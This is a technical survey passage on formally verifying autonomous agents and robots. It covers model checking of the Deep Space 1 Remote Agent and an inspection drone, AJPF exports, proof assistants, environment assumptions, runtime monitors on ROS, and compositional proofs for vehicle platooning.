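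The Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 on a Monday morning. About 20 hours later, the executive was stuck because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* puts the spacecraft 96 million kilometres from Earth at the time. The cause was the same gap between test and sleep, in another part of the code. The programmers had written that part after the 1997 study ended, so SPIN had found the same kind of fault but not this one. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had failed to trigger it, because the signal had to arrive within a very short interval.

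The Ames group then tried to find the flight error over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines in Java, and by Sunday checking the model had revealed the deadlock. People on both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which weakens the exercise as evidence for the tool. It still shows how much a narrow question helps. Simplifying the suspicious code took about two hours, whereas in 1997 the group had spent 12 person-weeks building the model and about a week checking it.

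### A house robot and an inspection drone

The Care-O-bot's decisions were already written as rules, so less had to be removed before translation. Researchers first described them in Brahms, a language for modelling agents, and translated the result into Promela. Dinh and Holvoet report in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions* that a follow-up study used the checker NuSMV with a carefully hand-written model. This approach handled more detailed information, verified some properties that SPIN could not, and took less time. By 2017 a tool called CRutoN could generate the NuSMV models automatically from an intermediate form of the rules, which is useful for a robot whose users can add behaviours.

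Around 2020, Dinh and Holvoet of KU Leuven put the decision rules of a pylon-inspection drone into five checkers to find out how much the choice of checker matters. The rules, which were already running on a DJI Matrice 100, map 16 variables, such as the state of the battery and the radio link, to 17 possible actions. The variables have 221,184 combinations of values, too many to write into a model directly as a table, so Dinh and Holvoet used a circuit-design algorithm, Espresso, to condense the table into one logical formula per action. In their small example, the drone lands if it is flying and has either reached its destination or run low on battery. The formulas give the same action as the table in every case, but the model is built on the assumption that the drone always measures the variables correctly.

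The requirements were that the drone lands only in predefined zones, never flies without permission, notifies its operator of four kinds of trouble, and in normal circumstances eventually completes the inspection. Each checker had 20 minutes per requirement. The times below are for requirements that hold under the necessary assumptions about the drone's surroundings. The simplified rules had only 64 combinations of values and left out the permission requirement.

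| Checker | How it searches | Simplified rules | Complete rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | state by state | 1.6 to 31.3 s | no result |
| SPIN | state by state | 0.5 s for one requirement, no result for two | no result |
| TLC | state by state | 1.1 to 1.4 s | no result |
| Alloy | runs of up to 50 steps, as one logical formula | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1.0 to 4.0 s |
| NuSMV | whole sets of states at a time | about 0.01 s | 0.02 to 0.6 s |

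SPIN could not handle the drone's 221,184 states, although it had checked up to 200,000 for the Remote Agent in seconds on a 1990s computer. The reason is probably the number of possible steps between states. Without added assumptions, the drone's surroundings can change in any way from one moment to the next, so every state can lead to every other, giving 221,184², or about 49 billion, possible steps. NuSMV avoids listing them because it stores sets of states as formulas. The formula for "flying with a low battery", for example, covers every combination of the other 14 variables at once. Alloy uses a solver to search for a violating run of up to 50 steps, so it would miss a violation that needs 51.

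Dinh and Holvoet conclude that checkers that explore states one by one are unsuitable for this problem, but they warn against generalising from one drone and do not claim that their models are the best possible. Their NuSMV model also defined the actions as abbreviations, which avoided 17 extra variables and gave NuSMV some advantage. Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about results of the form "model checking did not scale", because an engineer who had tried only SPIN would have drawn that conclusion about rules that NuSMV can check in under a second.

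### Letting AJPF build the model

People wrote the models of the Remote Agent and the drone by hand. AJPF can produce such a model automatically because it already builds a compact graph of the program as it searches. For each state, the graph holds a number and the truth values of the statements in the requirement, such as whether the agent believes it is in position. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and Webster switched off AJPF's own checking, let it complete the graph, and exported the graph in Promela for SPIN. The export discards everything else about the state, so a requirement about a different belief needs a new export.

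The test case was an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, checked against one requirement under a growing number of assumptions. With four assumptions, AJPF alone took 9 minutes 22 seconds, while the export and SPIN together took 8 minutes 37 seconds, of which SPIN took 10 seconds. With five, AJPF crashed while constructing the automaton for the requirement, while the export and SPIN together took 9 minutes 13 seconds.

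Exporting the graph saves little time on a single requirement because AJPF still has to run the program through every case. Reusing the graph for further requirements saves much more. The largest export took just under 9 minutes, and SPIN's times for all six requirements in the trial add up to 48 seconds, so one export followed by six checks would take about 10 minutes. AJPF alone needed nearly 37 minutes for the five requirements it could complete.

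An export for general use has to cover the whole graph, whereas AJPF can sometimes cut a search short when it is checking a specific requirement. Dennis and colleagues also point out that anyone seeking certification would have to show that both tools, and possibly their combination, are trustworthy, which can be very expensive. However, SPIN's checking algorithm has had decades of development and use, and the team has much less assurance that AJPF's own algorithm is correct.

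The same route leads to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Ordinarily JPF follows every outcome of a random choice without recording how likely each one is. Dennis and colleagues added a Java class that attaches a probability to each branch, and tested it on an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a potential collision 90% of the time. The agent itself contained no probabilities, only its simulated surroundings did. PRISM calculated the probability of

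□(P collision → ♢ A evade)

and returned 90%. In a more elaborate version, the aircraft also dealt with air traffic control and a navigation manager, which might tell it to land or change heading. The probability that it would take evasive action when a collision threatened fell to 30%. A yes-or-no checker would have rejected the requirement in both versions without revealing the difference.

The 90% figure depends on the formula's use of the operator A, which refers to the agent's latest action. The printed model includes a second collision threat, but failing to detect it doesn't lower the result, because "A evade" is still true from the first encounter and satisfies the formula for the second. For an aircraft that meets many others, such a requirement could overstate how often it reacts.

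Researchers have also put probabilities inside the agent. From 2021, Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder and colleagues at the University of Glasgow did this by encoding the BDI language CAN in bigraphs, a notation invented by the computer scientist Robin Milner. A bigraph represents a system as a diagram of nested and linked nodes, and rules replace one part of the diagram with another. In the encoding, beliefs, plans and intentions become nodes, and each kind of reasoning step becomes a replacement rule. If the rules for selecting plans and for the outcomes of actions carry probabilities, a tool can generate the reachable diagrams and PRISM can calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to complete an intention. The check uses the text of a CAN program and the definition of the language but does not run an interpreter, so the result does not cover mistakes in the interpreter on the robot.

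### Checking what a group could achieve

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems that can check properties AJPF's language cannot express. Some of these concern strategy, such as whether robots 1 and 2 can together keep the door in view whatever robot 3 does. Others concern knowledge. In the technical sense used here, an agent knows something if it is true in every state of the whole system that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one.

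Luckcuck and colleagues list a project on autonomous underwater vehicles in which engineers described the system in a restricted form of English, translated it into Stateflow (a diagram language for control software), and verified it with MCMAS. MCMAS takes a description of each agent's possible states and actions as input, so a BDI program has to be rewritten in those terms.

An engineer who translates "believes" as "knows" changes the requirement, because knowledge is true by definition and a BDI belief may be false. Beliefs should be represented as ordinary variables instead. Proving that a strategy exists also doesn't show that the agents follow it, since a Gwendolen agent takes the first plan that applies, even if a better one is available. Results about strategies are most useful early in design, for checking whether a task is possible at all.

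Dennis and colleagues named MCMAS as a future target for AJPF's exports. They would first have had to label each step in the graph with the action that caused it, because questions about strategies concern which actions the agents choose.

### Proof assistants

Each of these checkers needs a finite model, or at least a limit on the length of runs. Suppose a delivery agent handles parcels, each of which is waiting, on board or delivered. Ten parcels have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and forty have about 12 billion billion. Now take the requirement that the agent never believes it has delivered a parcel it did not pick up. A person can prove this for any number of parcels with three observations:

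1. At the start the agent believes it has delivered nothing, so the requirement holds.
2. Picking up a parcel adds nothing to the delivered list, so the requirement still holds afterwards.
3. The plan for delivering a parcel has a guard that requires the agent to have picked it up, so the requirement still holds after a delivery too.

If these are the only actions that change the relevant beliefs, the requirement holds in every run, however long. A proof assistant is software that checks such an argument step by step, and it requires the user or an automatic procedure to supply every case, even those that are similar to cases already proved.

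The agent language GOAL was designed with such proofs in mind. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced it in the early 2000s together with a proof theory, a set of rules for deriving properties of GOAL agents. In 2021 and 2022 Alexander Birch Jensen, at the Technical University of Denmark, formalised a verification framework for GOAL agents in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so that a computer could check the derivations. Isabelle has a strong record outside this field. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that engineers used it to verify seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). For GOAL agents, the Isabelle proofs cover a mathematical definition of the agent's beliefs, goals and actions, but not the software that runs GOAL programs.

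Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, tried to keep the proof closer to executable code. They used Soda, a small programming language that a tool can translate into Scala, which runs alongside ordinary Java software, and partly into the proof assistant Lean. Their example is a market in which a trusted mediator transfers goods and money between agents. They proved that changing an item in a list leaves the list's length unchanged, so an update never creates or destroys an item. The proof uses induction, so it holds for lists of any length.

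This is a very modest property, since it does not guarantee that the buyer gets the goods or that the seller gets the right amount of money. Mendez and Kampik chose it partly because even such simple facts take some effort to prove in Lean, and they say the approach needs much more work before it is useful to software engineers. They list the agents' own reasoning cycles among the things still to verify. Language models now write some Lean proofs, which may reduce the effort, but somebody still has to state the right theorem. The system handled about 4,000 transactions per second in the larger trials, so using verified code did not make it impractically slow.

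Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, used Soda to check behaviour against explicit rules. The user supplies a run, written as alternating states and sets of actions, and rules of twelve kinds, such as "this condition triggers that action" or "these actions may not happen together". The program splits the run into steps and compares each step with every rule. In one example, one rule is that an informed agent may not share a lie, so a run in which an informed agent shares one fails. When they add the agent's emotional state to the model and limit the rule to informed agents who are not emotionally conflicted, the run of a conflicted agent passes.

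The check always finishes, and the work grows in proportion to the number of rules times the length of the run. But it covers only the runs that the user supplies, so it is more like careful checking of test results than a search of everything the agent might do. Lean could add to this by proving statements about the checking program itself that hold for runs of any length, but only a fragment of Soda translates into Lean. *Soda* (2023), an earlier description of the language, lists packages, objects that refer to themselves and certain type constraints among the features that did not translate. Java libraries also have no counterpart in Lean.

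### When a proof about the model holds for the program

An error found in a model is easy to confirm, because an engineer can look for the counterexample's steps in the program. Every error that Havelund and colleagues at Ames found in their Promela model was also an error in the Lisp code. When the checker finds no errors, there is no counterexample to compare with the program. The group made most of its simplifications informally, without proving that they preserved the program's errors, and acknowledges that the model may have left some errors out.

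For a requirement that something bad never happens, the model has to be able to do everything the program can. Suppose each program state s has a counterpart m(s) in the model, with the same truth values for the statements in the requirement, and m takes the program's starting state to a starting state of the model. Suppose also that

if the program can step from s to s′, the model can step from m(s) to m(s′).

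Then every run of the program has a matching run in the model. If no run of the model reaches a bad state, no run of the program does either. The model may have runs that the program lacks, which can cause false alarms but not false assurance.

The model of the flight deadlock shows how easily this condition can fail. The real tasks counted events without limit and compared counters to see if anything new had arrived. To keep the search finite, the Ames group made the model's counter go 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. If exactly three events arrived while a task was busy, the model's counter would return to its starting value and the task would go to sleep. The real task would carry on, so the model lacks a step that the program has. The deadlock they found was real, but if the search had found no errors, the group would still have had to show that three events could never arrive while a task was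 busy.

They later built a better tool, which replaces the counters with true-or-false statements such as "the task's counter equals the event's counter" and uses an automatic prover to work out how each program step affects them. Where a statement could become either true or false, the model includes both outcomes. The model therefore covers the program's possible behaviour by construction, but it may be too coarse to prove what the user wants.

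Matching in one direction is not always enough, because a model with extra steps can keep going where the program is stuck and so hide a deadlock like the one on Deep Space 1. To rule that out, each step of the model must also correspond to a step of the program. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) takes this approach to GOAL. It describes the crucial step as transforming a GOAL program into a transition system, a graph of states and steps, that is equivalent under the language's formal definition. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) applies model checking to a variant of the language. The Glasgow group likewise proved that its bigraph encoding is faithful to CAN. Researchers do such a proof once for a language, and it then covers every program in that language, whereas a hand-built model like the Remote Agent's needs a new argument whenever the code changes.

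How carefully someone checks the fidelity argument also matters. Mendez and Brännström argue in a short paragraph that their checking function captures the meaning of the rule language it is based on. But as printed, the function tests a rule of the form "if g holds, f holds" only in the state at the start of each step. The last state of a run is not the start of any step, so a run that breaks such a rule only in its last state would pass. The error is easy to repair, and a proof assistant would probably have exposed it, because the user would have had to prove the claim for the last state too.

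Generating both the program and the model from one source removes the need to compare them by hand, but the result then depends on both translations being correct. Mendez and Kampik claim that Soda's translation into Scala is sound but do not prove it. Soda's two targets, Scala and Lean, also treat whole numbers differently. Scala's standard integer type stops at 2,147,483,647, and adding one to that gives a negative number, whereas Lean's integers have no upper limit. Even if one proved in Lean that a deposit never reduces an account's balance, a deposit in the running market would still reduce it if the balance were large enough.

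Mendez and Kampik did prove the correspondence for one part of the program, the calculation of a list's length. The simplest definition of length is convenient in proofs but crashes on a typical computer at about 10,000 elements. A faster definition works on long lists but is awkward to reason about. They proved in Lean that the two give the same answer for every list, so the program can use the fast one while the proofs use the simple one. Proving that an agent interpreter follows its language's definition would be the same kind of task on a far larger scale.

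## Assumptions about the environment and monitors that watch them

Even if the checked program matches the one on the robot, the proof does not cover the world that the program reacts to. AJPF takes the agent's perceptions from an environment model, a small Java program that simulates the agent's surroundings, because JPF can back up and restart Java programs but not a car's cameras, gearbox or driver. The result holds only for the perceptions that this model can supply.

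### Any combination at any step

The simplest environment model, which Dennis calls an unstructured abstraction, assumes nothing about how the world behaves. The engineer lists the perceptions that the agent's program can react to, and the model may supply any combination of them each time the agent acts or goes to sleep. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* recommends this model because the verification result then holds whatever information the agent receives. The model ignores even the effects of the agent's own actions, so a car that has just braked may next perceive that it has reached the speed limit.

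This generality makes the search large, and it means that absurd runs can violate sensible requirements. An engineer can't prove that a cruise control eventually brings the car up to the speed limit, because the perception that it has reached that speed may never arrive, however long the car accelerates. The rescue robot had the same problem, since nothing guaranteed that the rubble would ever clear.

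A structured abstraction leaves out combinations or sequences that the engineer believes will not occur. Every run that remains is also possible in the unstructured model, so a requirement proved for the unstructured model also holds in the structured one. The converse does not hold, because the program may misbehave in the cases that the engineer left out.

The satellite team wrote its assumptions into the requirement ("if planning succeeds, ..."), which made the automaton larger. Putting an assumption into the environment model makes the search smaller, because the checker never generates the excluded cases. But the assumption then no longer appears in the formula, so someone who reads only the formula will overestimate what the proof covers.

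### A cruise control with four perceptions

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on an intelligent cruise control agent. The agent has four true-or-false perceptions: `safe` (it is safe to accelerate), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. It accelerates towards the speed limit if it is safe and the driver is using neither pedal, and it brakes when `safe` becomes false.

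An unstructured model supplies all 16 combinations at every step. The team then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and never presses both pedals at once. Read as limits on a single step, these assumptions have the following effect:

| Driver's pedals | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | allowed | allowed |
| Brake only | allowed | allowed |
| Accelerator only | allowed | excluded |
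| Both | excluded | excluded |

Five of the eight cases remain. Each can occur with or without `at_speed_limit`, which leaves 10 combinations of the original 16.

The requirement was

□(B safe → □♢(B safe ∨ B braking))

In words, once the car has believed it is safe, at every later point it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The first condition excludes runs in which the car never believes it is safe, because the agent starts its braking plan only when it loses the belief `safe`.

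| Environment model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Unstructured, generated automatically | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| Structured, generated automatically | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The identical state counts in the first two rows are some evidence that the generator works correctly when there are no assumptions to encode. With the assumptions, the number of states fell by about two thirds and the time by about three quarters.

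The formula that Ferrando and colleagues print for choosing the permitted combinations requires exactly one member of each conflicting pair to occur, but the assumptions only forbid both from occurring together. Read literally, the formula would leave four combinations, in which the driver always presses the accelerator when it is safe and the brake when it is not. The agent would never encounter a driver with both feet off the pedals, the case it is meant to handle. This may be a slip in the text, since the team's later paper prints a different condition that avoids the problem. The state counts don't show which version the software used.

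### One description for the model and the monitor

A runtime monitor can check an assumption while the car drives. However, an environment model and a monitor written separately may encode slightly different assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues generate both from one trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. The events are perceptions appearing or disappearing and the agent's actions.

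In simplified notation, the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe looks like this:

```
Unsafe   = (+safe : Safe) ∨ (-safe : Unsafe) ∨ (-accelerates : Unsafe)
Safe     = (+accelerates : Pressing) ∨ (-safe : Unsafe)
           ∨ (+safe : Safe) ∨ (-accelerates : Safe)
Pressing = (-accelerates : Safe) ∨ (+safe : Pressing)
           ∨ (+accelerates : Pressing)
```

A plus sign means that a perception appears, and a minus sign means that it disappears. A colon means "and then", and ∨ means "or". Other operators join sequences end to end, interleave them, require that two expressions both hold, or apply an expression only to certain events.

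To build the environment model, a translator determines which combinations of perceptions the expression permits, numbers them, and writes Java code that picks one at random, so that JPF's search covers them all. The monitor is a Prolog program that tracks the current state of the expression. When an event arrives, the program moves to the next state if the current one allows that event, and otherwise reports a violation.

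The entries missing from the three lines above show what would trigger the monitor. `Unsafe` has no entry for `+accelerates`, so the monitor reports a violation if the driver presses the pedal when it isn't safe. `Pressing` has no entry for `-safe`, so it reports one if the situation becomes unsafe while the driver is pressing the pedal. This second case happens even with a careful driver whenever the car in front brakes during an overtaking manoeuvre, so ordinary traffic would break this assumption fairly often.

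The order of events also matters. The environment model gives the agent a whole combination at once, but the monitor receives changes one at a time. If the driver releases the accelerator just as the situation becomes unsafe, the combinations before and after are both permitted. But the monitor will raise an alarm if the sensor software reports the loss of `safe` first.

Ferrando and colleagues have not proved that the generated Java model allows everything the trace expression allows, and they list this as future work. If the model were narrower than the expression, the monitor would accept cases that the checker never covered. The formula with "exactly one" would produce such a mismatch.

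### A faulty program that passed

To show what the monitor is for, the team changed the agent. The original car prevents the driver from accelerating in an unsafe situation, and it brakes even if the driver's foot is on the accelerator. Many people think an autonomous vehicle shouldn't override its driver this way, so the team removed both restrictions.

The new program violates the requirement in the unstructured model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. It meets the requirement in the structured model, where the simulated driver never accelerates in an unsafe situation. The team then connected the program to a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time, and doing so in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. When the driver did this, the monitor logged an error with a message that the event `driver_accelerates`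 could not be accepted in the current state.

This demonstration uses one deliberately chosen fault, so it provides no estimate of how many wrong assumptions a monitor would catch in practice. But it shows that a successful check in a structured model can miss a fatal fault.

### Assumptions in plainer language

Trace expressions are hard to read, and colleagues told the team so. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, introduced a small language called EAASL that a compiler turns into trace expressions. It has three kinds of constraint:

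- *when*: the agent has one perception only while another holds (or does not hold).
- *before*: one perception or action has to come before another.
- *cause*: an action always produces a certain perception.

A different pair of assumptions reduced the cruise-control check from 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds to 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds.

One of the two assumptions was that the car perceives `driver_accelerates` before it perceives `at_speed_limit`. The team's reason is that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit, but `driver_accelerates` refers to the driver's pedal, and a cruise control is meant to accelerate without it. The structured model therefore left out every run in which the agent brings the car up to the limit by itself, and the monitor would raise an alarm the first time the agent did this. EAASL's plain wording makes such a mistake easier to spot, although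 it didn't prevent this one.

The check of a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover finished only when the model included assumptions about the environment. The rover's agent patrols four waypoints and has eight perceptions, such as whether its camera mast is open, so an unstructured model has 256 combinations per step. AJPF ran out of memory on that model, but with nine constraints it finished in 51 seconds after 10,438 states. Four of the nine were *cause* constraints, including one that a command to open the mast always results in an open mast.

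The team then made the mast fail in the simulation. The monitor reported a violation, but only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The constraint requires the mast to open before anything else relevant happens but sets no deadline. If the agent had waited for the mast before doing anything more, the monitor would have reported no violation during the wait.

### What an alarm can trigger

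When testing reveals a violated assumption, the engineers can weaken it, generate a new model, run the check again and go back to testing. For violations once the system is in use, Dennis lists three options: log them for later analysis, hand control to a human operator, or switch to a fail-safe mode. She does not discuss when each is appropriate.

An alarm means that the system has left the conditions under which the proof holds, but the system may still be safe. For example, a driver who touches both pedals may cause no harm. Ferrando and colleagues say that distinguishing dangerous violations from acceptable ones is a significant problem that they did not address. Handing over control at every violation will annoy drivers, but only logging violations would not help in the crash described above.

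The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, and the time per event didn't grow over runs of 500 events. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in 0.5 milliseconds. If the driver then needs two seconds to take over, the car travels another 60 metres, so the response to an alarm needs much more attention than the monitor's speed.

### What a monitor cannot detect

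In the cruise control, the monitor receives the same perceptions as the agent, so it can't detect a false perception that fits the assumptions. If a dirty radar reports `safe` when a lorry is stationary ahead, the monitor accepts it. The monitor can catch a sensor fault only if the fault produces a forbidden combination, such as when a stuck brake sensor reports braking while the driver accelerates. A second, independent sensor would help, provided that dirt or fog doesn't blind both. Ferrando and colleagues named noise and uncertainty in the agent's beliefs as future work in both 2018 and 2021.

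A monitor also checks only the run so far, so it can refute a safety property, such as "the driver never presses both pedals", but not a liveness property, such as "the driver eventually lifts off". Monitoring tools therefore often use a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false.

Adding a deadline to such an assumption allows a monitor to refute it. For example, "the driver lifts off within one second" is either true or false after one second. The timing results in the platooning study depended on assumptions about how long messages take to arrive and how long a car needs to change lane, which a monitor with a clock could also check.

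Assumptions about probabilities are harder to monitor. The aircraft radar in the PRISM example is assumed to detect 90% of potential collisions. One missed threat doesn't show that this figure is wrong, and even a radar that meets it will miss three or more threats out of ten about 7% of the time. A monitor would need many encounters to distinguish a radar that falls short of 90% from one that missed several threats by chance. It would also need some way other than the radar to know that a threat was present.

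### Monitoring robots that run on ROS

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), software through which separate components, called nodes, exchange messages. The tool ROSMonitoring inserts monitors between these nodes. Each monitor passes the messages it intercepts to an "oracle", a program that checks them against a stated property. Because the oracle is separate from the monitor, users can choose the logic in which they write the property. Several of the available logics can express deadlines.

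A ROSMonitoring monitor can record messages for later analysis, publish a warning as soon as a violation occurs, or act as a simple supervisor by withholding the offending message. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) verified the interface between the rover's agent and its surroundings in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, then used ROSMonitoring to check at runtime whether the simulated rover satisfied the Dafny model's assumptions.

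The original tool processed messages in the order they arrived. ROS normally preserves the order of messages on a single channel, but messages on different channels can arrive out of order. In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences on part of a fire-fighting drone. A battery node reports the remaining charge, a supervisor node classifies it as healthy, warning or critical, and a panel of lights shows the result. One property required every status report to match an earlier battery reading. The status often reached the monitor before the reading it was based on, so every run produced false reports of violations.

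The new version stamps each message with its publication time and holds messages back until it has at least one from every monitored channel. It then releases the oldest. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues proved that this restores the original order if each channel keeps its own messages in order. In ten runs, the monitor gave no wrong verdicts.

The drawback is that messages can be delayed. The supervisor sends the panel a request to change its lights only when the battery status changes, so after the first request that channel stayed empty until the charge fell to 40%, at the sixtieth reading. All other messages had to wait until then, the earliest for roughly two seconds at 25 readings a second. That delay is acceptable for a battery light but not for an obstacle.

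Holding messages back can also stop the robot. If the monitor withholds message A until B arrives, and a node sends B only after it has received A, neither message is ever delivered. To avoid this deadlock, the team had to restructure the supervisor node and leave one channel out of the ordering. Adding a monitor can therefore introduce a new fault. The researchers still wanted to prove that their example was free of deadlocks. Limiting how long the monitor waits would prevent them, but a late message could then arrive out of order again. In November 2024 the reordering was available only for ROS1, the older version of ROS.

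### From simulation to hardware

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) used monitors on a physical testbed. The system is a spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper, which has to choose where to grasp a piece of debris, grasp it and pull it closer without a collision. It isn't a BDI agent, but monitoring it involves the same problem of comparing a model with reality.

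The software existed before the verification began. The team modelled its architecture, wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise temporal meaning, proved some properties in Dafny and monitored others with ROSMonitoring. The requirements covered, for example, the choice of grasping point, where the gripper makes contact and the force it applies.

In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues say that the monitors could detect faults the team had injected. This shows that the monitors work for faults somebody anticipated. The physical tests were more informative because they exposed requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation but conflicted with the limits of the hardware. A simulation is also a model of the environment, though much more detailed than a random choice among 16 combinations, so a monitor that has run only in simulation has compared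 one model with another.

### Deriving assumptions automatically

In all these studies, people wrote the assumptions by hand, although tools that generate environment models have existed since the early 2000s. Ferrando and colleagues discuss one, the Bandera Environment Generator, and note that it is specific to checking parts of Java programs.

A more recent approach starts from the requirement and computes the weakest assumption that would guarantee it. In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an aircraft that relies on a neural network to interpret camera images. They left the network out of the analysis and synthesised a description of every sequence of network outputs for which the rest of the system stays safe. They proposed using this description as a runtime monitor for the network.

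The cruise control that doesn't override its driver shows why the weakest assumption is attractive. The team assumed that the driver never accelerates in an unsafe situation, which is a stronger assumption than necessary. The formula requires only eventual braking, so it seems enough that the driver eventually stops accelerating and the agent then brakes. A driver surprised by the car in front would satisfy this weaker assumption but not the original one.

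No monitor can refute an assumption that something "eventually" happens, and AJPF can't express "within one second", but an engineer could use both versions of the assumption. AJPF would check the program under the assumption that the driver eventually lifts off, written into the formula as the satellite team did, and the monitor would check that the driver lifts off within one second. A driver who meets the deadline also satisfies the weaker assumption, so the proof applies as long as the monitor reports no violation and the perceptions it receives are true.

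## Combining proofs about the agent with proofs about the rest of the robot

A monitor can detect some wrong assumptions about the robot's surroundings while the robot is running. But many of the agent's assumptions are about other parts of the robot, and engineers can check those before switching it on.

Proofs about the agent need to be combined with proofs about the rest of the robot because correct components can still make a faulty robot. Suppose a battery monitor reports `battery_low` when 10% of the charge is left, as specified, and AJPF has been used to prove that the agent then always heads for the charger. If the journey takes 15% of the charge, the robot stops on the way. Checking either component alone would not reveal that the warning level is too low for the distance.

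Results from different tools are also hard to combine. An AJPF result refers to beliefs and commands, an UPPAAL result to clocks and messages, and a proof about a route planner to points on a map. To draw one conclusion from all three, engineers have to show that a message in one result corresponds to a belief in another.

### Platooning: one proof about decisions, another about time

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, worked on this problem for the car platoons mentioned earlier. A person drives the lead car, and each car has a Gwendolen agent. To join in the middle, a car sends the leader a request. The leader tells the car behind the chosen position to drop back to leave a gap of about 17 metres, and then tells the joining car that it agrees. The joining car changes lane, closes up under automatic speed control, and switches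 to automatic steering once within 20 metres of the car in front.

AJPF could not check the whole procedure. It can't express deadlines, and checking a single agent already took about 12 hours. The team therefore ran two checks, each of which kept in detail what the other simplified:

| Part of the platoon | In AJPF | In UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the actual Gwendolen program | a small automaton that sends and receives the same messages |
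| Vehicle control | responses with no timing | an automaton with a clock |
| Messages | any combination may arrive | sent and received in step with the clocks |

The AJPF proof shows that a car that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. The UPPAAL proof, for a leader and three followers, shows that whenever a car has received an agreement, the car behind the chosen position has already made room. The UPPAAL checks took less than three seconds.

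A theorem then joins the two results. Let V1 and V2 be the control systems of two vehicles, A1 and A2 their agents, and C the link between them. A prime marks a simplified version, and ∥ means that the components run side by side. If φa is the requirement on decisions and φt the requirement on timing, the theorem reads:

- if V1′ ∥ A1 ∥ C′ satisfies φa,
- and V2′ ∥ A2 ∥ C′ satisfies φa,
- and V1 ∥ A1′ ∥ C ∥ A2′ ∥ V2 satisfies φt,
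- then the full system V1 ∥ A1 ∥ C ∥ A2 ∥ V2 satisfies both φa and φt.

The part of the theorem about φa holds because the simplified vehicle and link can do everything the detailed ones can. A reply that takes at most three seconds in the detailed version may take any length of time in the simplified one, so a requirement that holds without the deadline also holds with it. Each decision requirement concerns only one agent's beliefs and actions, so it still holds when a second car is added. For φt, Kamali and colleagues assume that an agent's reasoning takes no time, so replacing the agent with a simpler automaton doesn't change the timing of events. The theorem doesn't cover requirements that mix the two, such as "within five seconds the agent believes it has finished".

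For φt, the simplified agent must match the real program's timing and also send the same messages in the same circumstances. The team built the simplified agent, an automaton, by hand, then wrote temporal formulas describing its behaviour and checked in AJPF that the real program satisfies them. This is good evidence that the two behave alike, but it covers only the behaviour the formulas describe. Dennis notes that the simplified agent leaves out the handling of unexpected events, such as an agreement that nobody requested, so the timing result depends on the leader never sending one.

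Dennis concludes from the two results that a car never starts to join unless the gap is already open. That is the property a road authority would care about, but the conclusion requires two more conditions. The AJPF requirement must take its stronger form, with "until" instead of "never", which Kamali and colleagues also print. Every belief in an agreement must also come from an agreement that the leader sent for the current manoeuvre. A car that joined yesterday and kept the belief could satisfy both proved statements and still start to join when no gap is open.

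Even with these steps, the conclusion covers only the agent's command. In this design the driver steers the lane change by hand, and the proof does not rule out the driver moving over early. The UPPAAL model also assumes that cars always open a gap in time, and the team left the control systems that do this to the standard mathematics of control engineering.

The published timing results contain a discrepancy. The team assumes that changing lane takes 20 ± 5 seconds, and that making space and closing up take 10 ± 5 seconds each. Joining consists of making space, changing lane, closing up and restoring the spacing, which should take 30 to 70 seconds in total. However, UPPAAL reportedly confirmed a requirement of 50 to 90 seconds. The bounds for leaving the platoon have the same discrepancy, and both sets match exactly if making space takes 20 ± 5 seconds. Either the text or the formulas therefore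 probably describe a different version of the model. Anyone reusing the bounds should check which durations the model contains.

A more serious limitation is that the verified program has no procedures for late messages. The team wanted the platoon to tolerate short delays and dissolve after long ones, but AJPF could not verify any property when the program included those plans. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) extended the approach to spatial requirements.

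Longer platoons need a more general theorem. Trélat's seminar slides, *Compositional Verification* (2025), state one for n vehicles, but its condition on decisions covers every agent except the last. For two vehicles, it would require checking only A1, whereas the original theorem requires checking both agents. The condition also includes each car's link to the next car but omits its link to the previous one. Checking every agent with all of its links would fix both problems.

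### Contracts for a search-and-rescue rover

The platoon theorem suits one way of separating decisions from timing. A robot with many different components needs a more general way to combine results, and contracts provide one. A contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. If each component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption, engineers can reason from contract to contract without looking inside the components.

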